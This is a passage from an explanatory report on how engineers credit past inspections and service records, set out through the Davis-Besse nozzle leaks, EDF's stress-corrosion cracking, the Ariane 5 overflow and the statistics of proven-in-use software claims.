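
If the camera never reached a nozzle, the inspection could not have detected a leak there, so the formula for a clean check leaves the probability that the nozzle is cracked unchanged.

Nine of the 69 nozzles at Oconee had cracks, which allows a rough estimate for Davis-Besse. If each nozzle there had the same chance of being cracked, independently of the others, the expected number of cracked nozzles among the 24 that nobody examined in 2000 would be about three, and the chance of at least one would be 97%. For the four nozzles that nobody examined in any of the three inspections, the chance of at least one would still be 43%. The true figures may have been lower, since Davis-Besse was about three years behind Oconee in the ranking. But a single broken nozzle is enough to cause an accident, so a clean result for 65% of them is weak evidence that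 the whole head was sound.

The three nozzles that leaked were probably among the four at the top of the head that no inspection had covered. They were numbers 1, 2 and 3, and engineers number the nozzles outwards from the centre. It would have been fair to give credit for the inspections nozzle by nozzle, with none for those four.

Even for the nozzles that workers did examine, the inspections deserved only limited credit. Oconee's deposits were tiny and lay on a clean head. At Davis-Besse in 2000, workers needed crowbars to get the old boric acid off, and a small new deposit could easily have gone unnoticed beneath or beside it. NRC staff had warned about this in the bulletin and told operators to assume that boric acid came from a cracked nozzle unless they could trace it to something else.

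FirstEnergy attributed the boric acid to leaking flanges, though its own records gave good reason to doubt this. It had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only one in 1998, yet each time there was more boric acid on the head than before. In 2000 it recorded five leaking flanges, but according to the inspection team only four showed positive evidence of a leak. The fifth was on nozzle 3, where boric acid had built up so thickly under the flange that nobody could inspect it fully. FirstEnergy took the build-up as a sign that the flange was leaking and apparently did not consider that the acid might be coming from the nozzle below.

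The colour of the deposits was another clue. Boric acid from a flange leak is normally white, and under FirstEnergy's own corrosion procedure a rust colour was a sign that steel was corroding. In 1998 the company attributed the rust-brown colour to the deposits' age. As with the two scans of the United 1175 blade, anyone comparing successive records would have had reason to question that explanation.

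### How accurate were the records?

The August draft's figure of "approximately 90%" is hard to reconcile with the NRC staff's later count of 45 nozzles, or 65%. The draft also said the head had been cleaned in 2000 "to the greatest extent possible" while limiting the workers' radiation dose. The NRC team watched the video made after that cleaning and saw a thick layer of "lava-like" boric acid still around the nozzles at the centre.

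The older figures have problems too. The staff credited the 1996 inspection with covering 94% of the nozzles, but according to FirstEnergy's own record from that year, workers had examined only 50 to 60% of the head. The two figures measure different things, so both could be true. Still, anyone giving credit for the 1996 inspection would want to know how much of the metal around each nozzle the camera had shown.

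In a marked-up copy of the draft sent to colleagues the same morning, Cook (2001) corrected the description of the 1998 inspection. The draft had called it a VT-2, a formal examination for leaks under the US engineering code, but Cook removed the label after a colleague objected that he had not performed one. Cook also left out a suggested promise that, in the coming inspection, FirstEnergy would use other tests on any nozzle it could not see completely. Including it would have brought the letter closer to admitting that a camera might not be enough.

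### The risk estimate

The NRC also calculated the risk of letting the reactor run. Its staff put the frequency of a cracked nozzle causing a loss-of-coolant accident at about 1 in 50 per year, using some information from FirstEnergy. They multiplied this by FirstEnergy's own figure for the chance that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370:

$$2\times10^{-2}\ \text{per year}\times 2.7\times10^{-3}=5.4\times10^{-5}\ \text{per year}$$

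The result is about 1 in 18,500 per year, which roughly doubles the plant's normal estimated risk of core damage. The NRC put the added probability for the seven weeks between 31 December and 16 February at about 5 in a million.

GAO hired three engineering professors to check the estimate, and they found it too low and too uncertain to rely on. The NRC had not analysed the uncertainty, and the professors thought a proper analysis would have left the estimate's value in question. A slide from a 30 November staff briefing, reproduced in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, supports their view, because the top of its range for the added yearly risk is more than 100 times the bottom.

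Even if the estimate was accurate, it was too high. Under the guidance the staff had borrowed, the NRC would not generally approve a change that raised the risk by more than 1 in 100,000 per year, and this one raised it by five times that amount. The estimate for the seven weeks was ten times the level suggested in separate guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits.

The more basic flaw is that the calculation covered only circumferential cracks. It left out leaks from axial cracks and the corrosion those leaks could cause. It therefore could not serve as an independent check on FirstEnergy's argument, which also treated a broken nozzle as the danger and did not allow for a hole in the reactor vessel head.

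Engineers knew that boric acid could corrode steel, but they had badly underestimated how fast. In 1993 the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors had assumed that a leaking nozzle would corrode away at most 1.07 cubic inches of the head's steel a year. The cavity at Davis-Besse must have been around 200 cubic inches, and would have taken nearly two centuries to form at that rate. The 1993 figure came from a test on a different component, and the test report included a note that it might be too low in some cases. A test that resembled a reactor nozzle more closely gave corrosion of up to 2.37 inches a year. The industry's research institute documented that result in November 2001, when the NRC was deciding whether to issue the order.

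### The NRC's defence and its critics

The NRC stressed that it must rely on plant owners for complete and accurate information, which the law requires them to provide. Its officials argued that seven weeks was short, that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants, and that the cracks would hardly grow before February. Some staff were uneasy about the delay, but none had told managers that a nozzle was likely to come out. The agency also disputed that its estimate exceeded accepted levels, and GAO replied that the NRC seemed to be confusing a probability for seven weeks with a frequency per year.

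The defence based on FirstEnergy's information is only partly convincing. The NRC's staff knew before the compromise that the inspections had missed many nozzles, and other signs of trouble had reached the agency much earlier. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times, and filters there were collecting rust. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC resident inspector photographs of the rusty head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant at the time.

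*Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* goes further, arguing that the NRC had grounds to close the plant at once because the licence forbade any leakage through the pressure boundary and everyone involved thought a leak likely. It adds that the agency had no technical reason for choosing 31 December, and so could not explain why 16 February was worse. This is a strong argument against the way the NRC negotiated, though the paper treats probable leaks more strictly than the agency had been willing to in practice.

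The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO could not settle the matter from the files because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it decided. GAO did not necessarily fault the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time, but it objected to how the NRC had reached it, including the unrealistically high standard of proof.

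An NRC task force published its findings in September 2002. According to GAO, the task force concluded that the NRC had enforced the ban on leakage inconsistently, which may have encouraged the belief that leaking nozzles were not a serious safety matter. The task force also asked the NRC to check whether the models behind the susceptibility ranking were good enough for regulatory decisions, and to have inspectors look at whether refuelling schedules were cutting maintenance short. At Davis-Besse, the restart schedule had limited how much boric acid workers removed.

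### Penalties and new inspection rules

The NRC let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004, after FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs, other work and replacement power. In April 2005 the agency proposed a fine of $5.45 million, partly over inaccurate information about the head. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice, in which it accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The August 2001 draft appeared in 2008 as an exhibit in an NRC enforcement case.

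The NRC also changed what counted as an inspection. Under the old rules, an operator could leave the insulation on and miss some of the nozzles. In February 2003, the NRC ordered operators of the most susceptible reactors to examine the bare metal of the whole head at each refuelling, including all the way round every nozzle. They also had to test the nozzles with ultrasound or another non-visual method.

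## French reactors: old ultrasonic records read again for stress corrosion

In late 2021, Électricité de France (EDF), which then operated 56 power reactors, found an unexpected kind of crack in the pipes of one reactor. It then went back over old inspection reports from the rest of the fleet, looking for signals that inspectors had noticed and dismissed. EDF used these reports to decide which reactors to inspect first, whereas FirstEnergy had cited old inspections as a reason to put off new ones.

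### Two kinds of crack

The cracks were near welds in stainless steel pipes. Some of the pipes belong to the safety injection system, which pumps borated water into the reactor if it loses coolant, and others to the residual heat removal system, which cools the fuel after a shutdown. The cracks lay between the main reactor circuit and the first isolation valve, so closing the valve would not have stopped a leak there.

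Every ten years, EDF inspected some of these welds for thermal fatigue, in which repeated changes in water temperature make the metal expand and contract until a crack forms and grows. Stress corrosion cracking needs a susceptible metal, stress that pulls on it, and water of a certain temperature and chemistry. Engineers knew about it but did not expect it in these pipes. IRSN, the public institute that advised the French nuclear regulator, ASN, counted about 150 cases worldwide in thirty years in the main circuits of similar reactors and the pipes connected to them (IRSN, 2022). Such a crack can take decades to start, and inspections cannot detect it before then.

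In an ultrasonic inspection, a technician moves a probe along the outside of the pipe, and a crack on the inside reflects the sound. A fatigue crack has a fairly regular shape. In an opinion on EDF's methods, IRSN (2022) explained that a stress corrosion crack can be very fine and winds between the grains of the metal. Several often start together, then branch or merge. Such a crack is likely to scatter the sound and return a weaker echo. A panel of independent experts had approved EDF's procedure based on evidence about fatigue cracks.

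IRSN concluded that technicians could also detect a stress corrosion crack and then dismiss it. The first pass of a weld may leave a ridge inside the pipe, which reflects sound much as a crack does. When technicians picked up an echo, they used higher-frequency probes to decide whether it came from a crack or was "spurious". IRSN doubted that this worked, because thick stainless steel absorbs high frequencies and nobody had qualified the procedure for their use.

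### Civaux 1

On 21 October 2021, EDF told ASN that the second ten-yearly inspection of Civaux 1 had produced unexpected signals at welds on the elbows of safety injection pipes. According to ASN's *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2022), the first hypothesis was thermal fatigue. The old procedure had detected the new defect but could not identify it, so EDF cut out some of the elbows and sent them to its laboratory at Chinon. *Stress corrosion cracking affecting some French reactors* (Dubois, 2023) reports that in December the laboratory found stress corrosion instead.

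The same inspection had found nothing in 2011. The deepest crack that the laboratory had measured by February 2022 was 5.6 mm, in a wall nearly 30 mm thick. EDF (2022) later estimated that such cracks grow by less than 0.5 mm a year, which would make this one at least 0.6 mm deep in 2011, possibly too shallow to detect. ASN later told EDF to assume 1 mm a year, and at that rate the crack might not have existed in 2011. The 2011 result could therefore have been accurate, but it was poor evidence of the pipe's condition ten years later.

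EDF shut down Civaux 2 in November and the two reactors at Chooz, which share its design, in December, without waiting for proof of cracks at each one. The NRC had felt obliged to wait for such proof at Davis-Besse. All three French reactors turned out to be affected, as did Penly 1, a reactor of an earlier design that was undergoing its ten-yearly inspection.

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that new examinations at Chooz had found stress corrosion where earlier inspectors had recorded the signals as spurious. This gave EDF a reason to search the reports from every other reactor for the same mistake.

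### Rereading the reports

EDF had less to work with than Pratt & Whitney, which had kept images of its fan blades. According to IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2023), technicians did the old inspections by hand, without recording the signals or producing images, and could not measure a crack's depth. EDF had only what they had written down. It could find welds where a technician had noted an echo and attributed it to something harmless, but it could not re-examine the echo itself. It also could not find cracks whose echoes had seemed too weak to report.

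EDF (2022) analysed 72 result sheets from the latest ten-yearly inspections of its 56 reactors. In February 2022 it named six reactors to re-inspect within three months. It would inspect Bugey 3, Flamanville 1 and Flamanville 2 during planned shutdowns, and shut down Bugey 4, Cattenom 3 and Chinon B3 specifically for the inspections.

ASN's *Fissures de corrosion sous contrainte* (2022), a letter to EDF dated 11 April, listed nine reactors whose sheets now suggested stress corrosion: the six already mentioned, plus Cruas 2, Paluel 2 and Saint-Alban 2. EDF rated suspect welds at Paluel 2 and Saint-Alban 2 "P2", meaning that the old signal could have come from a stress corrosion crack but that re-inspection was not a priority.

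Even without the signals, IRSN could compare the written reports from different inspections. An echo from the shape of a weld should appear at every inspection, because the shape is there from the start. IRSN found reports in which technicians had attributed a signal to the weld's shape at the second ten-yearly inspection but not at the first, although the inspection programme was the same. A crack was a better explanation for these signals. The fan-blade scans and the deposits at Davis-Besse had required the same comparison.

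### How often the rereading was right

In early 2022, the only way to settle the question was to cut out the suspect welds, and EDF agreed to do this for the six priority reactors. The table gives the results for each reactor.

| Reactor | Design group | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bugey 3 | 900 MW | Not among the reactors with laboratory results by October 2022 |
| Bugey 4 | 900 MW | No cracks in the safety injection welds examined |
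| Chinon B3 | 900 MW | None in safety injection; stress corrosion at one residual heat removal weld |
| Flamanville 1 | 1,300 MW, P4 | Not among the reactors with laboratory results by October 2022 |
| Flamanville 2 | 1,300 MW, P4 | Probably stress corrosion |
| Cattenom 3 | 1,300 MW, P'4 | Probably stress corrosion; thermal fatigue cracks reported in 2023 |

The two "probably" entries are based on a November 2022 presentation in which EDF listed these reactors with others known to have cracks, and separately from those without defects. If that grouping means the two reactors had cracks, the suspicion was correct for two of the four reactors with results and wrong for the safety injection lines of the other two. The crack at Chinon B3 was found by chance in a different system and had started at a welding flaw.

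The old reports were a poor guide to which designs were at risk. By July 2022, EDF (2022) had concluded that the layout of the pipes mattered most. It rated the four N4 reactors, at Civaux and Chooz, and the twelve P'4 reactors as susceptible, and rated the 32 reactors of 900 MW and eight P4 reactors as having little or very little susceptibility. Eight of the nine reactors that the rereading had made suspect were in the less susceptible groups, and the ninth, Cattenom 3, was a P'4 reactor. Technicians were probably right to attribute many of the echoes to the shape of the weld.

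The rereading also missed at least one cracked reactor. Cattenom 1 was not among the nine, but in autumn 2022 EDF found signs of stress corrosion at two of its welds, up to 4.7 mm deep at one and 6.1 mm at the other. According to an ASN notice reprinted by the campaign group Sortir du nucléaire (2022), the regulator required EDF to repair both welds before restarting the reactor. The old inspection may have covered other welds, taken place when the cracks were smaller, or produced no echo that the technician thought worth noting.

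False alarms also kept Bugey 4 and Chinon B3 shut down until November 2022, when France was worried about its winter electricity supply. But metal cut from the two reactors helped show that the 900 MW reactors were at lower risk, which EDF could not have established from the old ultrasonic reports.

### What the regulator accepted

In *Stress corrosion phenomenon*, a notice of 1 March 2022, ASN described the review of supposedly spurious signals as part of the basis for EDF's inspection programme. It let EDF use the sheets to decide which reactors to inspect first. From April, EDF also had to make visual checks at the nine suspect reactors after any event that put unusual strain on the safety injection pipes.

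ASN did not accept clean results from the old inspections as enough to rule out cracking in a reactor, or even in the welds near a cracked weld. EDF had planned to extend its inspections from a cracked weld to those nearby. ASN replied in April that, given the old procedure's performance, one confirmed crack must lead EDF to question the state of all the reactor's other welds. ASN also held that a signal from the extra high-frequency probes could support a finding of damage, but that the absence of one was not enough to dismiss a signal from the detection probe.

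Earlier laboratory work was more reassuring, because cutting open a weld is much more likely to reveal an unexpected crack than probing the pipe from outside. EDF went back to the conclusions of its 2013 and 2014 examinations of welds from Saint-Laurent B2, Blayais 2 and Blayais 3, which had found no defects. New samples from the safety injection lines of four other 900 MW reactors had none either. ASN still wanted more evidence before accepting general claims about the 900 MW reactors.

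ASN was also unconvinced by EDF's claim that the cracks stayed shallow. EDF had said in February 2022 that every crack it had examined stopped within a few millimetres. ASN answered that EDF had examined too few cracks to estimate how large the biggest might be, especially in the 1,300 MW reactors.

By July, EDF had more than 70 laboratory assessments of welds from eight reactors, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon affecting nuclear power reactors* (2022), and had also examined welds on site with penetrant dye. On 26 July, ASN called EDF's strategy "appropriate". EDF would inspect every reactor by 2025, including those whose records showed no sign of cracking, and would begin with the most susceptible pipes. ASN wanted an earlier date for Belleville 2, a P'4 reactor that EDF had scheduled for 2024.

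### A method that keeps its signals

EDF first tried making the old ultrasonic procedure more sensitive. This "optimised" version produced many false positives, could not measure depth and still did not save the signals. By April 2022, EDF had decided to use it only in selected cases, including the remaining inspections at the six priority reactors.

EDF then developed an "improved" method that uses a different kind of probe, with 32 elements to send sound and 32 to receive it. The probe moves around the pipe and takes readings at 700 to 1,000 positions. Software turns the stored signals into images, which an analyst examines later. EDF compared the results with cut metal in 142 cases and claimed that the method would detect any stress corrosion crack more than 2 mm deep and measure its depth to within 1 mm.

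For these welds, EDF therefore had an estimate of the probability of detection based on the defect it was looking for. IRSN (2023) welcomed the stored signals as likely to make the examinations more reliable. Engineers can also reread the original signals if they later learn of another kind of crack. But the images are difficult to interpret, and engineers cannot always tell stress corrosion from a flaw dating from the weld's construction by this method alone. Formal qualification was still under way in 2023, and ASN told EDF to add 1.1 mm to each measured depth until it was complete.

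Parts of some welds gave signals that nobody could interpret. ASN's *Inspection strategy for stress corrosion cracking (SCC)* (2023), a letter of 30 March, set a limit on the length of these parts for pipes thought to be at low risk. If that length, counted along both edges of the weld, exceeded half the pipe's circumference, EDF had to inspect an equivalent weld during the same shutdown or carry out further checks.

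### The repaired weld at Penly 1

EDF attributed the cracks to thermal stratification. The safety injection pipes carry no flow in normal operation, but hot water from the main circuit can swirl partway into them. In certain layouts, hot water then sits above cold water in the pipe, and the temperature difference stresses the welds. This explained why reactors with different pipe layouts had different numbers of cracks. EDF's simulations also suggested that the metal deeper in the pipe wall was under compression, which would slow or stop a crack after a few millimetres.

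In early 2023, the laboratory found a crack at Penly 1 on a line that EDF had considered not susceptible to stress corrosion, because its layout did not lead to stratification. The crack was 155 mm long, about a quarter of the way round the pipe, and up to 23 mm deep in a 27 mm wall. At EDF's proposed growth rate of 0.5 mm a year, it would have taken 46 years to reach that depth, but Penly 1 had only recently had its third ten-yearly inspection, after about 30 years of operation.

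Welders had repaired this weld twice during construction, once to correct the pipes' alignment and once to remove a flaw. Such repairs can harden the metal and change its stresses, and may remove the compression that would otherwise stop a crack. ASN told EDF to assume that cracks grow by at least 1 mm a year, and later raised this to 3 mm a year for cracks deeper than 5 mm in repaired welds.

EDF argued that the discovery did not change its safety analysis, since its studies suggested that a reactor could keep its fuel cool even if two of the lines broke. ASN disagreed, saying that these studies did "not constitute a safety case" and could not alone justify running reactors with the riskiest kinds of repaired weld before EDF inspected them. In April 2023, after EDF supplied further analysis and added operating precautions, ASN let Nogent 1 and Cruas 2, which each had repaired welds on two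 lines, run until their planned shutdowns in September.

Because of the discovery, EDF also went back to the reactors' construction files. It identified 320 repaired welds on the two systems and classed 69 as highly sensitive. The list was incomplete. During inspections at Gravelines 1, EDF found a repaired weld that its national engineers had marked "data missing", and then found the record of the repair in the plant's own files. ASN told EDF to search the sites' documents for other missed repairs. Where no record could rule out a repair, EDF proposed to inspect the weld as if it had one of the riskier kinds of repair, and ASN approved.

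The search for stress corrosion also found thermal fatigue cracks at Penly 2 and Cattenom 3, one of them 12 mm deep. The old inspections were meant to find thermal fatigue, but nobody had expected it at these welds. The old programme's record on fatigue was therefore reliable only to the extent that it had chosen the right welds to inspect.

### The cost and the remaining inspections

EDF's French reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022, down from 360.7 TWh in 2021. Nuclear Engineering International attributes a loss of 81.7 TWh to stress corrosion and says this cost EDF about €29 billion, because the company had to buy replacement electricity when prices were very high. But 81.7 TWh is the entire fall in output between the two years, and other shutdowns contributed to it. The figure is still a plausible size for the loss, because the grid operator, RTE, estimated that stress corrosion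 made an average of 10.2 gigawatts unavailable during 2022, which is at most 89 TWh over the year.

In its annual report for 2024, ASN counted 80 cracks more than 2 mm deep, found since late 2021 in a programme covering more than 1,200 welds. Three large cracks in repaired welds could have caused a pipe to fail under high mechanical load. EDF had by then replaced all the lines it considered most susceptible and was due to finish inspecting the repaired welds by the end of March 2025.

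By the end of 2026, according to the same report, EDF will have inspected about 55% of the welds on the two systems that might be affected. ASN thinks this is enough for a good overview. For the other 45%, EDF and the regulator will rely largely on the argument that these welds are similar to the ones inspected. Simon (2024), in *Stress corrosion cracking in French reactors*, gives a reason for caution, which is that inspectors had found a few cracks in welds with no history of repair, on pipes where stratification was not expected either.

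## Ariane 5 and the reuse of software with a good record

Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after lift-off. The fault was in software that had never failed this way on the previous model, Ariane 4. The loss shows what can go wrong when engineers rely on a program's good record. They might reasonably expect that record to count for more than a reactor weld's, because a weld can fatigue or corrode after its last inspection, while a program that nobody edits stays identical to the copy that passed its tests.

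### A number too large for its format

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to its two inertial reference systems. Each used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to calculate the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these figures to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. One system was active, and the other ran alongside as a backup. Their design, and especially their software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

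Part of the software aligned the unit before launch, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. Its results were meaningless after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this feature let controllers restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it in the last few seconds, instead of repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

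One alignment result, the horizontal bias or BH, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so BH passed the limit and the conversion failed. The unit's processor then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup, which ran the same software and sensed the same motion, had shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier.

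The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired. According to the board's timings, the alignment function would have switched off about ten seconds after it failed.

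### Three unprotected variables

The developers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion. They protected only four, because protection takes processor time and the project wanted to keep the computer's workload to a maximum of 80%. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they believed each either was physically limited or had a large safety margin.

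They were right about BH on Ariane 4. If BH rose in proportion to horizontal speed, and speed rose steadily with time, BH would have reached only about a quarter of the limit before the alignment function stopped. This estimate is crude, but it suggests why nobody worried.

The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave them unprotected, but the source code contained no explanation, so an outside reviewer would have struggled to find the assumption behind that decision. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

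The decision to shut down the processor came from a habit of planning for random hardware faults. If a component breaks in one unit, it makes sense to turn that unit off and use the working one. But a design error is present in both units, so the backup did not help. The board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

### Why the tests missed it

The supplier tested the inertial unit under harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 was expected to produce. But nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, mainly because the specification did not include them. The board concluded that engineers could have exposed the failure by mounting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory from the actual flight, and it failed in the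 same way.

The project had another opportunity in its simulations of complete flights. The original plan was to include real inertial units in these simulations, but in 1992 the project decided to replace them with software models. It gave four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the main computer's navigation.
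- Engineers could simulate equipment failures only with a model.
- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which complicated the connection between them.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some precision to test the whole system together. The first argument amounts to relying on an earlier check, and that reliance was unsound. Each level of testing was supposed to cover whatever the level below had left out. The people testing the system relied on the equipment tests, which followed a specification that did not include a trajectory.

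Given the same inputs and starting state, this part of the program would always produce the same result. A test with the Ariane 5 trajectory would therefore almost certainly have revealed the overflow, while no number of tests with the Ariane 4 trajectory could have done so. The clean record on Ariane 4 was accurate, but it came from flights on which the error could not occur.

The project had assumed that software was correct until it was shown to be at fault, and the board recommended assuming instead that it was faulty until shown to be correct. The board also asked the project to identify every implicit assumption the flight software made about the values it would receive, and to include trajectory data in specifications and tests.

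### Rules for crediting software with a past

Civil aviation and industry both have rules for reusing software. The main aviation standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for developing and checking airborne software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains how to reuse software approved under earlier versions of that standard. If the software has an acceptable history, was developed to a strict enough level and needs no changes, its original approval may serve as the basis for the new one.

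Developers may also lack the evidence that DO-178C normally requires, perhaps because they wrote the software for another industry. They can then offer its operating history, which the aviation rules call service history, as evidence for some of the objectives. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), an FAA-funded study, sets out the criteria. The FAA's scheme for reusable components, which gives full or partial credit, is a separate route.

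Outside aviation, the general standard for safety-related electronics is IEC 61508, which calls this kind of credit "proven in use". Cristal Standards (2026) lists the main conditions for claiming it. According to the equipment supplier Omron, a proven-in-use claim also needs analysis and testing if the old and new conditions of use differ in any way.

| Route to credit | Version | Environment | Failure reports |
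|---|---|---|---|
| Previously approved software | Unchanged, or changed after an impact analysis | Development level strict enough for the new installation | Applicant checks service problems, directives and open reports, and plans to fix any that matter for safety |
| Service history under DO-178C | Controlled throughout, with every change identified | Similar use and hardware; relevant combinations of inputs have occurred | Complete error history, with any rising trend explained and safety problems corrected |
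| FAA reusable component | Same configuration for every user | Developer's stated assumptions hold; user checks timing and memory on the new computer | Users report problems to the developer and the FAA |
| Proven in use under IEC 61508 | No significant design change during the period | Matches the intended application | Operators record, classify and investigate failures |

These rules did not govern Ariane, but its inertial software is a useful test of them. The software could have passed the check for previously approved software, since it had no record of this failure and was practically unchanged. The service-history criteria are stronger because they require an analysis of which inputs the software has received. Mutuel and colleagues describe a related rule for air traffic software, DO-278A, that fits the case even better. If earlier use kept certain abnormal inputs from reaching the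 software, the applicant must show that the new use will also keep them out, or do more testing. Horizontal speed built up more slowly on Ariane 4, which had kept large values of BH from reaching the software.

The FAA also requires a reusable component to handle out-of-range data and wants developers and users to test that it does. This is a good safeguard because nobody has to predict which new condition will produce the bad value. But a developer who is convinced that a variable can never go out of range may not think to test that case.

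Few service histories meet the criteria. Mutuel and colleagues found that most paths through their decision process ended with the applicant discarding the history. They saw limited scope for using it at Level D, the aviation level for software whose failure would have only minor effects. They also reported that the NRC did not accept software service history for the most critical nuclear uses. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes an earlier review of the same question. A US company wanted to use software in new reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without a failure, and the NRC asked for an assessment of that argument.

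### What 10,000 clean uses can show

Suppose a program has completed 10,000 uses without a failure. As Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains, engineers with a large number of failures can estimate the failure rate by dividing the failures by the operating time. With no failures, that gives a rate of zero, which is too optimistic. It is better to ask how high the rate could be before such a clean run became implausible. If each use fails independently with probability p, the largest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is:

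$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

Engineers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For any long record without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of uses gives the same kind of upper limit. For 50 rocket flights without a failure, the limit is about 6% per flight, which is weak evidence for an expensive launch.

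Now suppose that 1% of the new use is of a kind that the program has never met. The old bound still applies to the other 99%. For the unfamiliar 1%, the record gives no bound, so in the worst case the program fails every time:

$$0.99\times0.0003+0.01\times1\approx0.0103$$

The overall rate could therefore be about 1%, or 34 times the original bound. A million clean uses of the old kind would make the first term negligible but leave the total at 1%. Every Ariane 5 flight would have been of the unfamiliar kind.

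The calculation also assumes that somebody notices and reports each failure. If users report only one failure in ten, 10,000 uses with no reports are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. The uses must also vary in a representative way, because running a deterministic program 10,000 times on the same input, from the same starting state, amounts to one test.

Some standards nonetheless accept a fixed period of use without failure. Mutuel and colleagues cite ED-153, a European standard for air navigation software, which accepts a minimum of 8,760 hours (one year) at its second-strictest level but does not allow this kind of credit at its strictest. By the same arithmetic, a year without failure shows only that the software fails less than about once in 2,900 hours.

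### How far a long record can go

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little a clean record can contribute to the most demanding safety claims in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose assessors begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the software then runs for T hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

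$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours})=\frac{T}{T+t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has an even chance of completing another 1,000 without failure. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one copy. A thousand copies running at once would need 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that other evidence, such as a good development process or the success of earlier products, was strong enough to make up for the missing hours.

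The objection is much weaker for modest claims. A thousand copies would need to run for only about four months to show a rate below one failure in a million hours. IEC (2016) set requirements for claiming that existing software is proven in use at safety integrity levels 1 and 2, the two less demanding of the four levels in IEC 61508. Limiting the credit to these levels is sensible, provided that the thousand copies have run under the conditions the new one will face.

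Later work also challenged the assumption that assessors start out knowing nothing. Engineers usually have some evidence about how well a program was built, but they can rarely put a probability on every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian methods, they state one or two beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. In 2011, Peter Bishop and colleagues analysed claims of this kind. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a program fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the program always fails if the engineer is wrong, so the engineer can claim a failure rate of only about 1 in 100. But a single clean use would rule out that case, and after a thousand clean uses the worst-case figure falls to about 1.4 in 100,000.

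Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) applied the approach to the belief that a program has no faults. If assessors initially give this a 50% chance, then after any number of uses without failure, the chance of completing the same number again without failure is at least 83%. If they start at 90%, it is at least 97%. Both figures are well above the even chance in the earlier calculation, but assessors still need good grounds for their initial belief.

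A low failure rate applies only to the mix of uses in which it was observed, whereas evidence of correctness can carry over to a new mix, because a program without faults keeps working when its uses change. But engineers usually judge correctness against a specification, and the one for Ariane's inertial unit left out the new trajectory. Even a proof that the software met that specification might not have revealed the error.

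A new version raises a further problem, which also affects comparisons between successive AI models. Littlewood and colleagues (2020) considered a replacement that assessors are certain is more reliable than the old program. Giving the new program the old one's range of possible failure rates and then updating on its clean tests can produce a result that is too optimistic, even though the method may seem cautious. Suppose the old program might have failed on every use, while the improved one might fail once in 10,000. A short series of clean tests would rule out the first possibility but hardly affect the second.

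Mutuel and colleagues propose a simpler way of giving credit: judge the whole system from outside and set a minimum period of service for each level of assurance. They argue that this would avoid the need for detailed internal data, which defeats most claims under the present criteria, though they acknowledge that the approach needs more research. It could make good use of long records from varied fleets, but judging Ariane 4 from outside would probably not have revealed that BH had a limit.

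Another defence of reuse is that rewriting software can introduce new errors. The inquiry board presumed that this was why the project had left the alignment function alone. It's a good reason to prefer old code to new code, but engineers still need to test the old code in its new conditions.

### Which test results survive a change

When developers modify software, they begin with a change impact analysis to decide which old test results still count. Under the FAA scheme for reusable components, they trace the change from the requirements through the design and code to the tests, and identify everything it could affect. They also examine memory, timing, build tools, and the flow of data and control between components. The FAA's examples of potentially harmful changes include those that leave less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time spare. Developers then use the analysis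 to identify which tests to repeat and which new ones to write.

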